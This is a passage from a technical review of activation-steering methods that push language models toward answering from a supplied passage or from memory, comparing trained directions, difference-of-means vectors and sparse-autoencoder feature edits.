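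Copying one direction can have a larger effect than copying the whole state if the remaining directions have the opposite effect. For example, copying the whole state might raise the log odds of Paris over London by 4 because one direction raises them by 6 and the remaining directions together lower them by 2. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the loss, so that the direction was trained to match the effect of copying the whole state instead of to produce the largest possible effect. They recommend always reporting the effect of copying the whole state next to that of a trained direction, because copying the whole state involves no training and so shows what the network itself does at that point.

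An early experiment by Minder and colleagues partly makes this comparison. They copied the entire residual stream at the last token from one run to the other, one layer at a time, and the choice of source appeared to switch after layer 16. This supports the view that layer 16 is a place where the model represents the choice, but it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from $u$. Pair accuracy is too coarse to determine this, because it records which answer the model gives but not how much the edit changed the probabilities.

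They also have evidence from models that they did not edit. For each version of Llama, they measured the average component along $u$ under each of the two written instructions and took the difference as the separation between the two requests. This separation correlated with pair accuracy at 0.908, and they found high correlations in Gemma and Mistral as well, so versions that follow the instruction well tend to have a larger separation along $u$. This makes it less likely that $u$ is a purely artificial direction, but the versions are closely related models, and a model that follows the instruction probably separates the two requests along many other directions too. Further tests are needed to show whether an unedited model depends on $u$ to choose its source.

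### Using the context or copying from it

The fall in accuracy on arithmetic raises a different doubt, about whether the setting of 6 makes the model use the information in the context or only copy an answer from it. On base Fakepedia the two have the same result, since the passage states the answer. The multi-hop questions hardly separate them either. In the item about Tunis, the model has to reason to know which word to pick, but it can copy that word, "France", from the passage.

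Arithmetic items can separate direct copying from reasoning with the context. Some contexts state the result of the whole expression, such as (5 + 1)/2 = 7. Others change only part of it, such as 5 + 1 = 8, so the model has to work out that the answer is now 4. Minder and colleagues report that models generally did better when the context stated the answer, both after fine-tuning and under steering. They say more work is needed to distinguish direct copying from using context within a chain of reasoning.

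This pattern would appear if $u$ mostly controlled copying, but also if the model lacked the skill to do the task. A model may select the context correctly and then fail to calculate with a redefined number, particularly when it must reply in one word, without intermediate steps. The weak results with written instructions suggest a lack of skill, because the model fails even when told what to do. A useful test would use only items that the model solves when told to follow the context and whose answers don't appear in the text. If steering failed on those items, $u$ would be mostly a direction for copying.

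Even when copying is possible, the two settings may not be equally effective. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) covers steering in three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters, using prompts that always contain a false answer. Steering from copying to recall restored the true answer on up to 74% of PopQA questions in the best model, but on at most 25% in OLMo-2 1B. Overall, copying was easier to induce than recall. Pair accuracy hides such an asymmetry because it counts a failure in either direction the same.

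### When the two sources agree or complement each other

Every training pair for $u$ contains a conflict, so training doesn't determine what the component along $u$ should be when the passage and the model's memory agree, or when the answer needs both. In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue that one dimension is too few for these cases. If context counts as positive and memory as negative, the sum is about zero both when the two contribute strongly and when neither contributes.

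They tested the one-dimensional subspace on instruct models from the same three families, using both versions of Fakepedia as well as StrategyQA and OpenBookQA, which include items whose sources agree or complement each other. The answer tokens' components along $u$ overlapped heavily between the different kinds of item, and their averages were close to zero. This is a good reason not to use the component along $u$ to measure how much each source contributed to an answer. It is weaker evidence against using $u$ to control which source the model follows, since Minder and colleagues trained it to separate requests to use the context from requests to use memory when the two conflict, and not to tell conflicts from agreements.

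Islam and colleagues replace $u$ with two directions at right angles, $u_c$ for context and $u_p$ for memory, and set both components:

$$\tilde h = (I - P)h + c\,u_c + p\,u_p$$

where $P$ now projects onto the plane that contains both directions. They learn the pair by starting from a prompt that asks for both sources and copying in one component at a time from a prompt that asks for a single source. Training on StrategyQA instead of OpenBookQA gave nearly the same directions, with a similarity above 0.9 for each, so the result doesn't depend heavily on the choice between those two datasets.

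To test the control, they compared the steered answer with the model's answer when the prompt asks for the same source. On base Fakepedia, Llama's answers matched 93% of the time when they set the context component higher and 86.5% when they set the memory component higher. When they set both to 2.5, which isn't possible with a single $u$, the answers matched those to a prompt asking for both sources 91.5% of the time. These figures measure agreement with the model's own behaviour, not correctness, so they aren't comparable with the 83% of Minder and colleagues.

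Steering along the two directions also had some effect on longer text. Islam and colleagues regenerated 450 of Llama's responses to prompts that supplied source documents. They set the memory component slightly below its usual level in hallucinated text and the context component to its usual level in non-hallucinated text. A larger Llama model, acting as judge, marked 193 responses as hallucinated, down from 243 without steering. Setting only the memory component reduced the number to 202, and setting only the context component reduced it to 221.

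## Computing a steering vector from contrasting prompts

Researchers can also compute a steering vector without training it, using only ordinary runs of the model. They run one set of prompts that should favour the context and a contrasting set that should not, average the activations of each set, and subtract one average from the other. Ostermann and colleagues, who compare published adaptation methods, judge that these vectors need less data and computing than trained ones, but that there is weaker evidence that they generalise. Subtracting the averages leaves every consistent difference between the two sets in the vector, even those unrelated to the choice of source, so the main decision is which prompts to contrast.

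### Averaging and subtracting

Let $h_i^{+}$ be the residual stream at the last token of the $i$-th prompt that favours the context, at some chosen layer, and let $h_i^{-}$ be the same for its contrasting prompt. With $N$ pairs, the *difference of means* is

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

For example, suppose the residual stream has only three numbers. For the question about the capital of France, a prompt with a passage gives (5, 3, 2) and the question alone gives (1, 1, 1). For a question about Poland, the two prompts give (5, 3, −3) and (1, 1, −2). The differences are (4, 2, 1) and (4, 2, −1), and their average is $v$ = (4, 2, 0). The third number depends on the country, and its changes cancel in the average.

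Suppose the first number represents the choice of source, while the second only reflects the prompt's length. The average can't separate them, because both change in the same way in every pair. If the model is answering a new question and its residual stream is (2, 3, 7), adding $2v$ gives (10, 7, 7). The second number has risen from 3 to 7 even though the prompt's length hasn't changed. Whether this does harm depends on how later layers use that number.

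Methods other than averaging can also turn pairs of activations into a vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) analyses an idealised case in which one fixed shift separates the positive prompts from the negative ones. The difference of means recovers that shift, but the alternatives often don't. One alternative takes the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. In the example, the differences vary only in the third number, so this method would return the direction for the country. Another trains a classifier to separate the two sets. It may find nearly the right direction, but the length of its vector depends on training choices such as the learning rate.

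### The ContextFocus contrast

Anand and colleagues computed the vector for their method, ContextFocus, from 1,501 NQ-Swap questions. One of the questions is who played Mike Stivic in the sitcom *All in the Family*. The positive prompt contains an instruction to answer from the provided context, a passage in which Mirai Nagasu played the part, and the question. The negative prompt contains only the question. For each positive prompt, the researchers drew one of 20 wordings of the instruction at random, so that the vector would not depend on a particular phrase. They then added twice the average difference between activations on the positive and negative prompts to the residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at layer 13, at every token after the prompt.

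This contrast compares two kinds of prompt rather than two kinds of behaviour. The negative prompts contain no passage, so the model never rejects one. The positive prompts do contain a passage, but the model may not follow it. With a similar prompt, the unsteered model gave the context answer on only 55.5% of NQ-Swap questions, and the researchers don't describe filtering out the other cases. Many activations in the "positive" average therefore probably come from runs that would have ended in some other answer.

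The test prompts also contain a passage and an instruction to answer according to it, so the unsteered model is already in the positive condition. If the activations during the answer resemble those at the end of the prompt, the prompt has already moved them by about $v$ from where the bare question would leave them, and ContextFocus strengthens this effect by adding another $2v$.

### What each part of the contrast contributes

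The ContextFocus prompts differ in both the passage and the instruction. Anand and colleagues computed one vector from each difference to separate their effects. They also tried a multiple-choice contrast, a form of the established technique contrastive activation addition. The two prompts in each multiple-choice pair contain the same passage, question and two options, and differ only in the letter at the end, which selects one of the options. One option begins "According to the context" and names Nagasu, and the other begins "Notwithstanding the context" and names Rob Reiner, who actually played the part. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on NQ-Swap.

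| Contrast used for the vector | Context answers | Parametric answers | What else differs between the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unsteered) | 55.5% | 22.8% | |
| Passage and question, against question alone | 67.0% | 11.4% | Presence of any passage; a much longer prompt |
| Instruction, passage and question, against passage and question | 64.0% | 18.1% | Presence of any instruction; a slightly longer prompt |
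| Instruction, passage and question, against question alone (ContextFocus) | 75.4% | 8.0% | Presence of a passage and of an instruction; a much longer prompt |
| Multiple choice, context option against memory option | 69.5% | 12.1% | The answer letter, balanced across items; the opening words of the chosen option |

Anand and colleagues conclude that contrasting the passage and the instruction jointly is critical. But the combined vector has no ingredient that the separate vectors lack. If $s$ is the instruction, $c$ the passage and $q$ the question, then

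$$h(s,c,q) - h(q) = \left[h(c,q) - h(q)\right] + \left[h(s,c,q) - h(c,q)\right]$$

so the combined vector is simply the sum of the other two, apart from any differences in the random choice of wordings. The gains add up as well. The passage vector raises context answers by 11.5 points and the instruction vector by 8.5, which makes 20.1 before rounding, and the combined vector raises them by 19.9. The scores therefore give no sign that the two parts work better together than one would expect from their separate effects.

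The combined vector is also likely to be longer than either part, and a longer vector changes the model's activations more at the same multiplier. When the researchers tested different strengths, doubling the combined vector's multiplier from 1 to 2 added about ten points. They don't report tuning the strength separately for each contrast, so some of the combined vector's lead may come from its length. Comparing each vector at its own best strength would be fairer.

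The multiple-choice contrast is the best matched of the four because it holds the passage, question and length fixed. Its lower score is weak evidence against it, because the researchers chose its layer (12) using 45 multiple-choice questions but chose the ContextFocus layer using 200 open-ended questions like those in the test.

The answer letters do need to be balanced, and the researchers made A the context option in half of the items. If A had always been the context option, the average difference would mostly have represented the letter A. Yuan and Vlachos (2026), in *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, show how misleading such a vector can be. They tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on small logic problems, and it answered "entailment" every time, even when asked whether "Alice is married to Alice" follows from "Alice is married to Bob". To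 compute a steering vector, they subtracted the model's average activations on failures from those on successes. When they applied the vector only to problems whose answer was "contradiction", accuracy rose from 0% to 100%. When they applied it to problems the model already solved, accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%, because the model now answered "contradiction" to those too.

Nearly all the successes had been "entailment" answers and nearly all the failures had been missed contradictions, so the vector had captured a preference for one label over the other rather than an improvement in logic. Yuan and Vlachos suggest balancing the labels within both sets, removing the component of the vector that directly favours a label, or swapping the labels in the templates. They also recommend routinely running their second test, on cases that the model already handles correctly.

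### Reliance on the context, or a bundle of differences

The passage vector is the easiest part of ContextFocus to check for confounds, because Lou and colleagues ran controls on the same contrast with the sign reversed. They replaced the conflicting passages with passages that supported the true answer, and then with irrelevant ones. On NQ-Swap, the three vectors had cosine similarities of 0.87 to 0.90 with one another, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means directions at right angles. The vector therefore mostly reflects the presence of a passage in the prompt, whatever the passage is about.

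That trace is enough to steer the model. On MacNoise, pushing Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct towards memory raised parametric answers from 46% to 74% with the conflicting-passage vector and to 62% with the irrelevant-passage vector. Pushing towards the context raised context answers from 27% to 45% and 34%, respectively. An irrelevant passage doesn't contain the answer, so the model can't have been relying on the passage to answer the question when the researchers recorded the activations. Lou and colleagues take the stronger effect of conflicting passages as evidence that their vector captures more than general sensitivity to context. This is reasonable, but the irrelevant-passage vector produced more than half of the effect towards memory on MacNoise without any conflict. Pushing away from the trace of a passage may simply make later layers process the prompt as if it had no passage.

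The instruction vector avoids this confound because both of its sets contain the passage, but the outputs suggest that it carries other effects of being told how to answer. The passage vector adds 11.5 points of context answers and removes 11.4 points of parametric answers, as expected if the model only switched its source. The instruction vector adds 8.5 points but removes only 4.8, so a good part of its gain must come from outputs that had matched neither answer. Those outputs may have become more direct or closer to the wording of the passage.

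Steering with the combined vector also shortened the average reply of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ConFiQA, from 31 tokens to 16. Unsteered replies often give the memorised answer and then mention that the passage disagrees, which a reply that only repeats one sentence from the passage can't do. A shift towards short, extractive replies would therefore raise the score even if the model's tendency to trust the passage stayed the same. This can't be the whole effect, because the short reply still has to contain the false name instead of the true one. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, steering raised context answers on single-hop questions from 59% to 68%, while the average length across ConFiQA barely changed, from 27 tokens to 25.

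One of Anand and colleagues' examples suggests that the vector does more than encourage copying. The passage describes the first *Harry Potter* book, and the question is about a prophecy in the fifth. The unsteered model answers at length from memory, while the steered model replies that the provided text does not mention a prophecy. The passage contained no answer to copy, so the vector seems to have made the model keep more strictly to the supplied text, as the positive prompts instruct. The researchers picked this single example, and a systematic test would use many questions whose passages lack the answer.

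On this evidence, the combined vector mixes the effect of having a passage in the prompt, the effect of an instruction to stay within that passage, and probably a preference for shorter answers. Some of these components do change which source the model uses, and in Lou and colleagues' tests the ContextFocus vector also worked in reverse, raising parametric answers on NQ-Swap from 34% to 45%. The combined vector may be adequate for getting more context answers on prompts like those in the test. It is less suitable for studying how the model selects a source, and it could work poorly on prompts that call for some components but not others, such as a request for a long answer based on a document.

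Better-matched prompts would leave fewer unrelated differences in the vector. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes a strict design for other behaviours, with about 50 pairs per behaviour. Both prompts in a pair use the same template, one with the behaviour expressed and the other with it suppressed. As a check, the researcher extracts the differences again and compares their average direction with the stored vector. For source selection, the natural equivalent is Minder and colleagues' training pair, which differs only in the instruction about which source to use. Anand and colleagues did not include this contrast in their comparison. Another option is to contrast a relevant passage with an irrelevant one, which cancels the effect of having a passage at all.

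Contrasting prompts can also isolate the wrong variable. *That's Deprecated!* (2025), which covers code generation, subtracts average activations on regular prompts from those on prompts that conflict with the model's memory. This difference reflects whether there is a conflict rather than which source the model uses to resolve it. The method then projects the difference onto the direction of a trained classifier, so the contrasting prompts determine only the sign and length of the steering vector. How well the vector worked depended heavily on the task and on which source the researchers wanted the model to use.

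### Which activations to average

Even with fixed prompts, the researcher has to choose where to read the activations. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) compares the options on three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Its targets include mentioning dogs, writing with many emoji, refusing requests and giving nonsensical answers. It holds the intervention method fixed and keeps the best result over a range of layers and strengths, so its success rates are useful mainly for comparing sources of activations.

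Steering vectors computed from activations at the last token of a prompt that requests the behaviour had an average success rate of 48%. Averaging activations over the text of an answer that displays the behaviour, without the prompt, gave 20%. Ye and colleagues conclude that activations contain much more useful information when the model is about to produce the behaviour than after it has done so. They tested this further with tasks such as giving the antonym of a word, where the computation is over once the answer appears. Activations from just before the answer again steered far better than activations that included it.

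Some vectors from prompts with answers did work well, averaging a 43% success rate. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a model halfway through an emoji-filled reply is also preparing to continue it. When they removed the component of these vectors along a direction computed from the states just before the behaviour, success fell by 8 to 22 percentage points.

In line with this advice, ContextFocus takes activations at the last token of the prompt. The multiple-choice contrast takes them at the answer letter, after the choice, which might be part of the reason for its lower score. But Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found no such disadvantage when comparing seven kinds of prompt on 36 multiple-choice datasets about the behaviour and personality of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The prompts used an appended answer, an instruction, worked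 examples or a combination of these, and no kind was consistently better. The studies may differ because of their tests. Braun measured the relative probability of the two answer tokens, which suits a vector computed at an answer token, whereas Ye and colleagues judged free text. Tests of source selection usually ask for free text, so Ye and colleagues' result is probably the better guide, although they did not test a choice between context and memory.

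Braun's vectors for the same behaviour also pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost at right angles) to 0.86, but their average effects were similar. A high score for ContextFocus therefore does not show that its direction is the only one that makes a model use the context.

Ye and colleagues also improved the subtraction itself. The state just before an answer reflects the requested behaviour, but also the question, the chat format and any opening words of the reply. Their *tail subtraction* removes this shared material by subtracting the activation on a second prompt that has the same final question and opening words but lacks the part requesting the behaviour. For averaged vectors, this raised success from 35% to 55% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 60% to 86% in Gemma-2-9B-IT, compared with using an ordinary negative set. ContextFocus already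 does much the same, because each pair of prompts ends with the same question. But the part missing from its second prompt includes an entire passage, so tail subtraction cannot separate the use of the passage from its presence.

### How many examples the average needs

Far fewer than 1,501 questions may be enough. Suppose that each pair's difference is the true vector plus independent noise at right angles to it, and let $r^2$ be the squared length of the noise divided by that of the true vector. The average of $N$ differences then has a cosine similarity to the true vector of about

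$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2/N}}$$

In the datasets that Braun found hardest to steer, a single difference was typically more than four times as long as the average difference vector, which corresponds to an $r^2$ of at least 15. For $r^2$ = 15, the formula gives a similarity of 0.93 with 100 pairs and 0.95 with 150. Braun measured similar values with appended answers. For most datasets, the vector from 100 pairs had a similarity above 0.9 to the vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs gave more than 0.95. With an instruction and no appended answer, ten pairs were usually enough.

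Anand and colleagues used questions from ConFiQA to test how stable their contrast was. A vector from 1,500 questions had a similarity of 0.9999 to one from 13,500, and the scores did not improve with more data. Computing the smaller vector took about 13 minutes on an A100 GPU. They did not test fewer than 1,500 questions, but their reported similarities fit the formula with an $r^2$ of roughly 0.5, and at that value 50 questions would give a similarity of about 0.995. *To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) makes this plausible with a result on a different behaviour. When steering was used to help compressed reasoning models finish their answers, 50 samples per class worked about as well as 100 or the full set.

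Small samples may still limit how strongly one can steer. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), vectors computed from few examples worked best at low strengths, while those from more examples kept improving at higher strengths before the text broke down. As the sample grew, the raw difference between the two sets shrank but steering improved, presumably because the part that disappeared was noise.

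A stable vector can still contain unwanted differences between the two sets of prompts, such as the presence of a passage. Averaging removes what varies from pair to pair but keeps what all the pairs share. A crude contrast may even converge faster, because adding a passage and an instruction changes every prompt in a similar way. Braun found that, within one kind of prompt, behaviours were easier to steer when the differences from individual pairs pointed in similar directions. Adding instructions made the differences agree more closely but did not make the vectors steer better. Agreement between pairs can therefore help predict which behaviours will respond to steering, but it is a poor way to choose between contrasts.

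The choice of questions may matter more than their number. On ConFiQA's single-hop questions, the vector that Anand and colleagues computed from NQ-Swap raised context answers from 35% to 71%, while their vectors from ConFiQA's own training questions reached only 55%, whatever the sample size. This is surprising because vectors from the same dataset should do at least as well. The researchers don't explain the gap, which could come from the passages or from differences in how the two experiments were set up.

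## Selecting and editing sparse-autoencoder features

With an SAE, a researcher can keep only the features that go with the choice between London and Paris, and leave out the unrelated differences that a difference of means picks up. Zhao and colleagues built SpARE on this idea. In Gemma-2-9B, it edits about 400 features and can push the model towards either the context or its memory. A later method, key path identification, gets higher scores with 8 to 15 features, but it pushes the model only towards the context.

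### How SpARE chooses features

SpARE starts with questions whose passages contradict the model's memory. It runs the model on them without steering and sorts them into two groups, those the model answers from the passage and those it answers from memory. For each question, it takes the residual stream at the last token of the prompt and uses the SAE to convert it into feature activations. Control improves with more examples up to about 128, and hardly at all after that.

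Every prompt in both groups contains a conflicting passage, so SpARE avoids the main confound in ContextFocus, where only one set of prompts had a passage. But the two groups contain different questions, because SpARE sorts prompts by how the model answered them. Longpre and colleagues found that their model gave memorised answers more often for dates and numbers than for names, so a feature that only responds to questions about dates could look like a feature for answering from memory.

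The researchers then score each feature by its *mutual information* with the model's choice. If $Z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, and $Y$ is the source the model used, either context ($C$) or memory ($M$), the score is

$$I(Z_i;Y) = \sum_{z}\sum_{y\in\{C,M\}} P(z,y)\,\log\frac{P(z,y)}{P(z)\,P(y)}$$

Mutual information measures how much a feature's activation reveals about whether the model answers from context or from memory. If the model answers 100 questions from context and 100 from memory, a feature that is active on 80 of the context questions and 20 of the memory questions has a mutual information of 0.28 bits, out of the 1 bit needed to know the choice for certain. A feature that behaves the same way in both groups scores zero, however active it is. This example treats features as on or off, but the researchers' estimate also accounts for how strongly they activate.

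In each layer, the researchers keep the highest-scoring features until their scores add up to a fixed share of the layer's total: 7% for Llama-3-8B, 6% for Llama-2-7B and 1% for Gemma-2-9B. For Gemma, this leaves about 400 features across six layers, or roughly 0.05% of the dictionary entries in those layers.

Mutual information doesn't indicate which source a feature favors, so a feature that is mostly active before answers from memory can score as highly as one that is mostly active before answers from context. The researchers therefore assign each selected feature to the source for which its average activation is higher. In Gemma, about 240 become context features and 160 become memory features. The higher average also becomes the feature's target, a reference level for the edit. In the formulas below, $z_{C,i}$ is the target of a context feature and $z_{M,i}$ is the target of a memory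 feature. Each is zero for features not assigned to that source.

### How SpARE edits an activation

To steer towards memory, SpARE removes context features and adds memory features. If $z_i$ is a feature's activation on the current input, the amounts to remove and add are

$$z_i^- = \min(z_i,\, z_{C,i}), \qquad z_i^+ = \max(z_{M,i} - z_i,\, 0)$$

Suppose that, in the prompt about the capital of France, one context feature has an activation of 3 and a target of 5, and one memory feature has an activation of 1 and a target of 4. SpARE subtracts min(3, 5) = 3 from the context feature, leaving 0, and adds max(4 − 1, 0) = 3 to the memory feature, bringing it to its target. If the context feature had started at 7, SpARE would have subtracted 5 and left 2. If the memory feature had started at 6, SpARE would have added nothing. To steer towards the context, the researchers swap the two sets of targets.

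SpARE then converts these amounts into a change in the residual stream. With $f_i$ as the direction of feature $i$ and $\alpha$ as the steering strength, the edited state is

$$h' = h + \alpha \sum_i \left(z_i^+ - z_i^-\right) f_i$$

In the example, with $\alpha = 1$, the edit subtracts three times the context feature's direction from the residual stream and adds three times the memory feature's direction. The researchers apply the edit only at the last token of the prompt, in four layers of each Llama model and six layers of Gemma. Its size depends on the input, much as it does when Minder and colleagues set the component along $u$ to a constant.

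Adding the edit to the original residual stream $h$ preserves the information that the SAE fails to reconstruct. If $\hat h$ is the SAE's reconstruction of $h$, then $h = \hat h + e$, where the error $e$ contains everything the dictionary missed. Editing the list of activations and decoding it into a new residual stream would discard $e$, and when Zhao and colleagues tried this, accuracy fell to nearly zero.

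The dictionaries' reconstruction error can be large. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) measured it while applying SpARE's recipe to conflicts between a model's memory and a tool's output. Public dictionaries left 23% to 34% of the variance in activations unexplained in Gemma-2-9B-it, and 41% to 51% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Some of these dictionaries were trained on the base versions of the models, which makes the fit somewhat worse.

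Changing $h$ directly also allows stronger edits. SAE activations can't be negative, so editing the list of activations can at most reduce a feature to zero. Zhao and colleagues use $\alpha = 2$ for Llama-3-8B. In the example, that subtracts six times the context feature's direction from a state that contained three times that direction. In practice, the removal rule therefore pushes the feature well past zero, to a state that the dictionary can't represent.

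### How much SpARE changes the answers

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' main results, scored by exact match. The "best rival" is the highest score among three other activation-editing methods: adding a difference of means, overwriting the residual stream with an average from other prompts (a task vector), and spectral editing (a projection method).

| Model and dataset | Context answers, unsteered → SpARE | Best rival | Parametric answers, unsteered → SpARE | Best rival |
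|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 42.7% → 77.7% | 57.1% | 26.6% → 47.5% | 37.9% |
| Llama-2-7B, NQ-Swap | 41.7% → 69.3% | 48.0% | 22.2% → 43.8% | 31.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 46.0% → 73.8% | 61.5% | 26.3% → 44.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 69.4% → 92.2% | 88.5% | 19.0% → 30.7% | 26.2% |
| Llama-2-7B, MacNoise | 62.4% → 87.3% | 86.9% | 22.4% → 35.4% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 59.3% → 88.0% | 61.5% | 17.1% → 35.5% | 29.8% |

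SpARE raises the rate of context answers by 23 to 35 points and the rate of answers from memory by 12 to 22 points. It also makes the model less sensitive to the worked examples in the prompt. For Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, steering reduced the spread in the rate of context answers across five sets of examples from 8.4 points to 1.2.

The results towards memory may be weaker partly because the models don't know some of the answers. Zhao and colleagues checked that the models could answer the development questions from memory, but they don't describe the same check for the test questions. However, their conversion scores are also weaker towards memory, even among questions where the unsteered model gave one of the two answers. They attribute this asymmetry to a general preference for context.

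SpARE beats the best rival in every row, but the margin ranges from less than half a point to 27 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the SAE's effect, because SpARE edits four or six layers, whereas the researchers seem to have applied the rivals to one layer at a time and reported the best. The prompts differed too. For the difference of means and the task vector, the worked examples paired false passages with true answers, which demonstrated ignoring the passage, while SpARE's examples contained no conflict. Averages from prompts that demonstrate one policy may transfer badly to test prompts that demonstrate none.

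### Removing, adding and doing both

Zhao and colleagues tested the parts of the edit separately on NQ-Swap. When they only added the features of the desired source, accuracy was lower than without steering. When they only removed the features of the other source, accuracy was zero in both directions.

They interpret the zero as a sign that removal works, since the original behaviour has gone. But zero is surprisingly bad, because Llama-3-8B gives the parametric answer to 27% of these questions without steering, and deleting features for using the context should leave at least those answers alone. Their disappearance suggests that the features SpARE removes also do something every answer needs, such as producing a short reply in the right format. Or subtracting more of a feature than was present may leave a state that later layers can't use unless the added features bring it back into range.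 In either case, removing the selected features does more than change which source the model uses.

A third variant did not use the min and max rules. It added all the targets of the desired source and subtracted all the targets of the other source, regardless of the current activations. This amounts to adding a fixed steering vector, and it left accuracy close to the unsteered level. Taken alone, this result would strongly support adapting the edit to each input.

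A newer result makes Zhao and colleagues' ablation less convincing. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) describe building a fixed vector, like the one in the ablation, from the features that SpARE's ranking selects. Their vector raised the success rate on knowledge conflicts in Llama-2-7B from 38% to 70%. The ablation's vector may simply have had the wrong strength, because the best strength for the full edit may not suit a version without the min and max rules. If so, most of SpARE's effect could come from the choice of features rather than the rules for adjusting them.

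### Why a high score can pick the wrong features

Mutual information measures correlation, so a feature can score well without affecting the answer. Suppose feature A makes the model read its answer from the passage and also activates features B and C in later layers. All three will be more active before the model answers from context. But adding B and C to the residual stream may barely change the answer, and it still moves the state in directions that other computations use.

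*Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* tested steering with one feature at a time. In layers 30 and 31 of Gemma-2-9B, most of the context features selected by mutual information changed few of 200 answers. A handful changed many, and some of these changed more answers alone than the whole selected set did together. The most effective feature in layer 30 ranked fairly low, so SpARE can include it only by also including all the weaker features ranked above it.

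Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a different test. They took the 100 top-ranked features in Gemma-2-2B, kept the top 50, and replaced the rest with 50 chosen at random from ranks 51 to 150. Over 32 attempts, some of the new sets steered better than the original 100. When they increased the number of features from 100 to 1,500, performance rose quickly, then levelled off or fell. The pattern held for four ways of ranking features, so it isn't peculiar to mutual information.

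They attribute this to *feature splitting*. Because training rewards an SAE for using few features at once, the SAE often divides one concept among several similar features. Only some of these score highly, though the others might steer equally well. They therefore add the closest neighbours of each top-ranked feature, giving less weight to the less similar ones. This raised SpARE's success rate on knowledge conflicts from 69.7% to 71.3% in Llama-2-7B, from 59.8% to 60.1% in Gemma-2-2B and from 61.3% to 62.9% in Gemma-3-12B. These gains are small, so missing neighbours are probably not the main problem with SpARE's selection.

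### Ranking features by what activates them

The key-path study takes the opposite approach and discards most of the selected features. It looks for the ones on which the others converge, on the reasoning that if steering with many different features ends up activating the same one, that feature probably does much of the work. The procedure has five steps:

1. In each of a wide range of layers, take the ten context features with the highest mutual information. For Gemma-2-9B, the range is layers 18 to 36, which gives 190 candidates.
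2. Steer with each candidate alone on ten questions. In its own layer and in every later layer, record the five features whose activation rises the most on average.
3. Count how many candidates raise each feature in this way, and rank the candidates by that count.
4. Steer with each of the top-ranked features alone on 200 questions. The layer that contains the most effective one is the *key layer*.
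5. Keep the top-ranked features in the key layer and the layers before it, and add them all at once.

The count in the third step is the feature's *indegree*. For candidates $u$ and $v$,

$$\text{indegree}(v) = \sum_{u} \mathbf{1}\left[v \text{ is among the five features that } u \text{ raises most in } v\text{'s layer}\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

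Indegree favours later layers. A feature in layer 18 can be raised by at most the ten candidates in its own layer, while a feature in layer 36 can be raised by all 190. The fourth step corrects for this by selecting the key layer with a direct test of how each feature affects the answers. That test may account for much of the final set's effect. The researchers show that the final set beats each of its members, but they don't compare it with a set chosen only for its members' individual effects, so it is hard to know how much the counting adds.

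The edit is simpler than SpARE's. The researchers multiply each feature's direction by the largest activation they found for that feature and by a coefficient that is the same for every feature, then add the result. They remove nothing. In Gemma, the most effective feature is in layer 28 and has a maximum activation of about 60, so with a coefficient of 0.9 they add about 54 times its direction.

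On MacNoise, eight features are enough in Gemma-2-9B. On NQ-Swap, the method uses 11 features in Gemma and 10 to 15 in the two Llama models. The method and SpARE use the same public dictionaries for Gemma, so their published feature lists can be compared. Three of the eight MacNoise features are also on SpARE's list, and the other five are in layers 26 to 28, which SpARE doesn't edit. Of the 11 NQ-Swap features, six are on SpARE's list and five are in the layers it doesn't edit. SpARE's list therefore includes every one of these features that is in a layer it edits, so its disadvantage in Gemma comes from the layers it leaves out, the many other features it includes, or the way it edits features.

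### Results for the smaller set

The table gives the rate of answers from the context after steering towards it. This study tests only questions on which the unsteered model ignored the passage, so every rate is below 3% before steering, and the figures aren't comparable with those in the SpARE table. STA, another SAE method, selects features that differ between the two groups in both how strongly and how often they are active.

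| Model and dataset | STA | SpARE | Key path identification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, NQ-Swap | 61.2% | 68.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, NQ-Swap | 24.0% | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B, NQ-Swap | 31.7% | 69.5% | 79.3% |
| Llama-3-8B, MacNoise | 47.2% | 55.7% | 63.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MacNoise | 38.3% | 54.3% | 58.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, MacNoise | 14.8% | 43.0% | 75.8% |

Key path identification has the highest score in every row. It raises the average rate from SpARE's 56.7% to 66.8%, a gain of about ten points, or 18% in the relative terms the researchers use. More than half of the total gain across the six rows comes from Gemma on MacNoise, where the researchers attribute the 33-point gap to SpARE's choice of layers. The average gap in the other five rows is under six points. With Llama-3-8B on NQ-Swap, the gap is four points, about the same as the spread between repeated runs.

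Ten features match or beat hundreds, which is still impressive. Allowing 30 candidates per layer instead of ten, with the size of the final set fixed, reduced the number of converted answers from 150 to 135 in Gemma and from 141 to 132 in Llama-3-8B. Allowing only five made little difference in Gemma but reduced the number to 114 in Llama, so having too few candidates can also reduce conversions.

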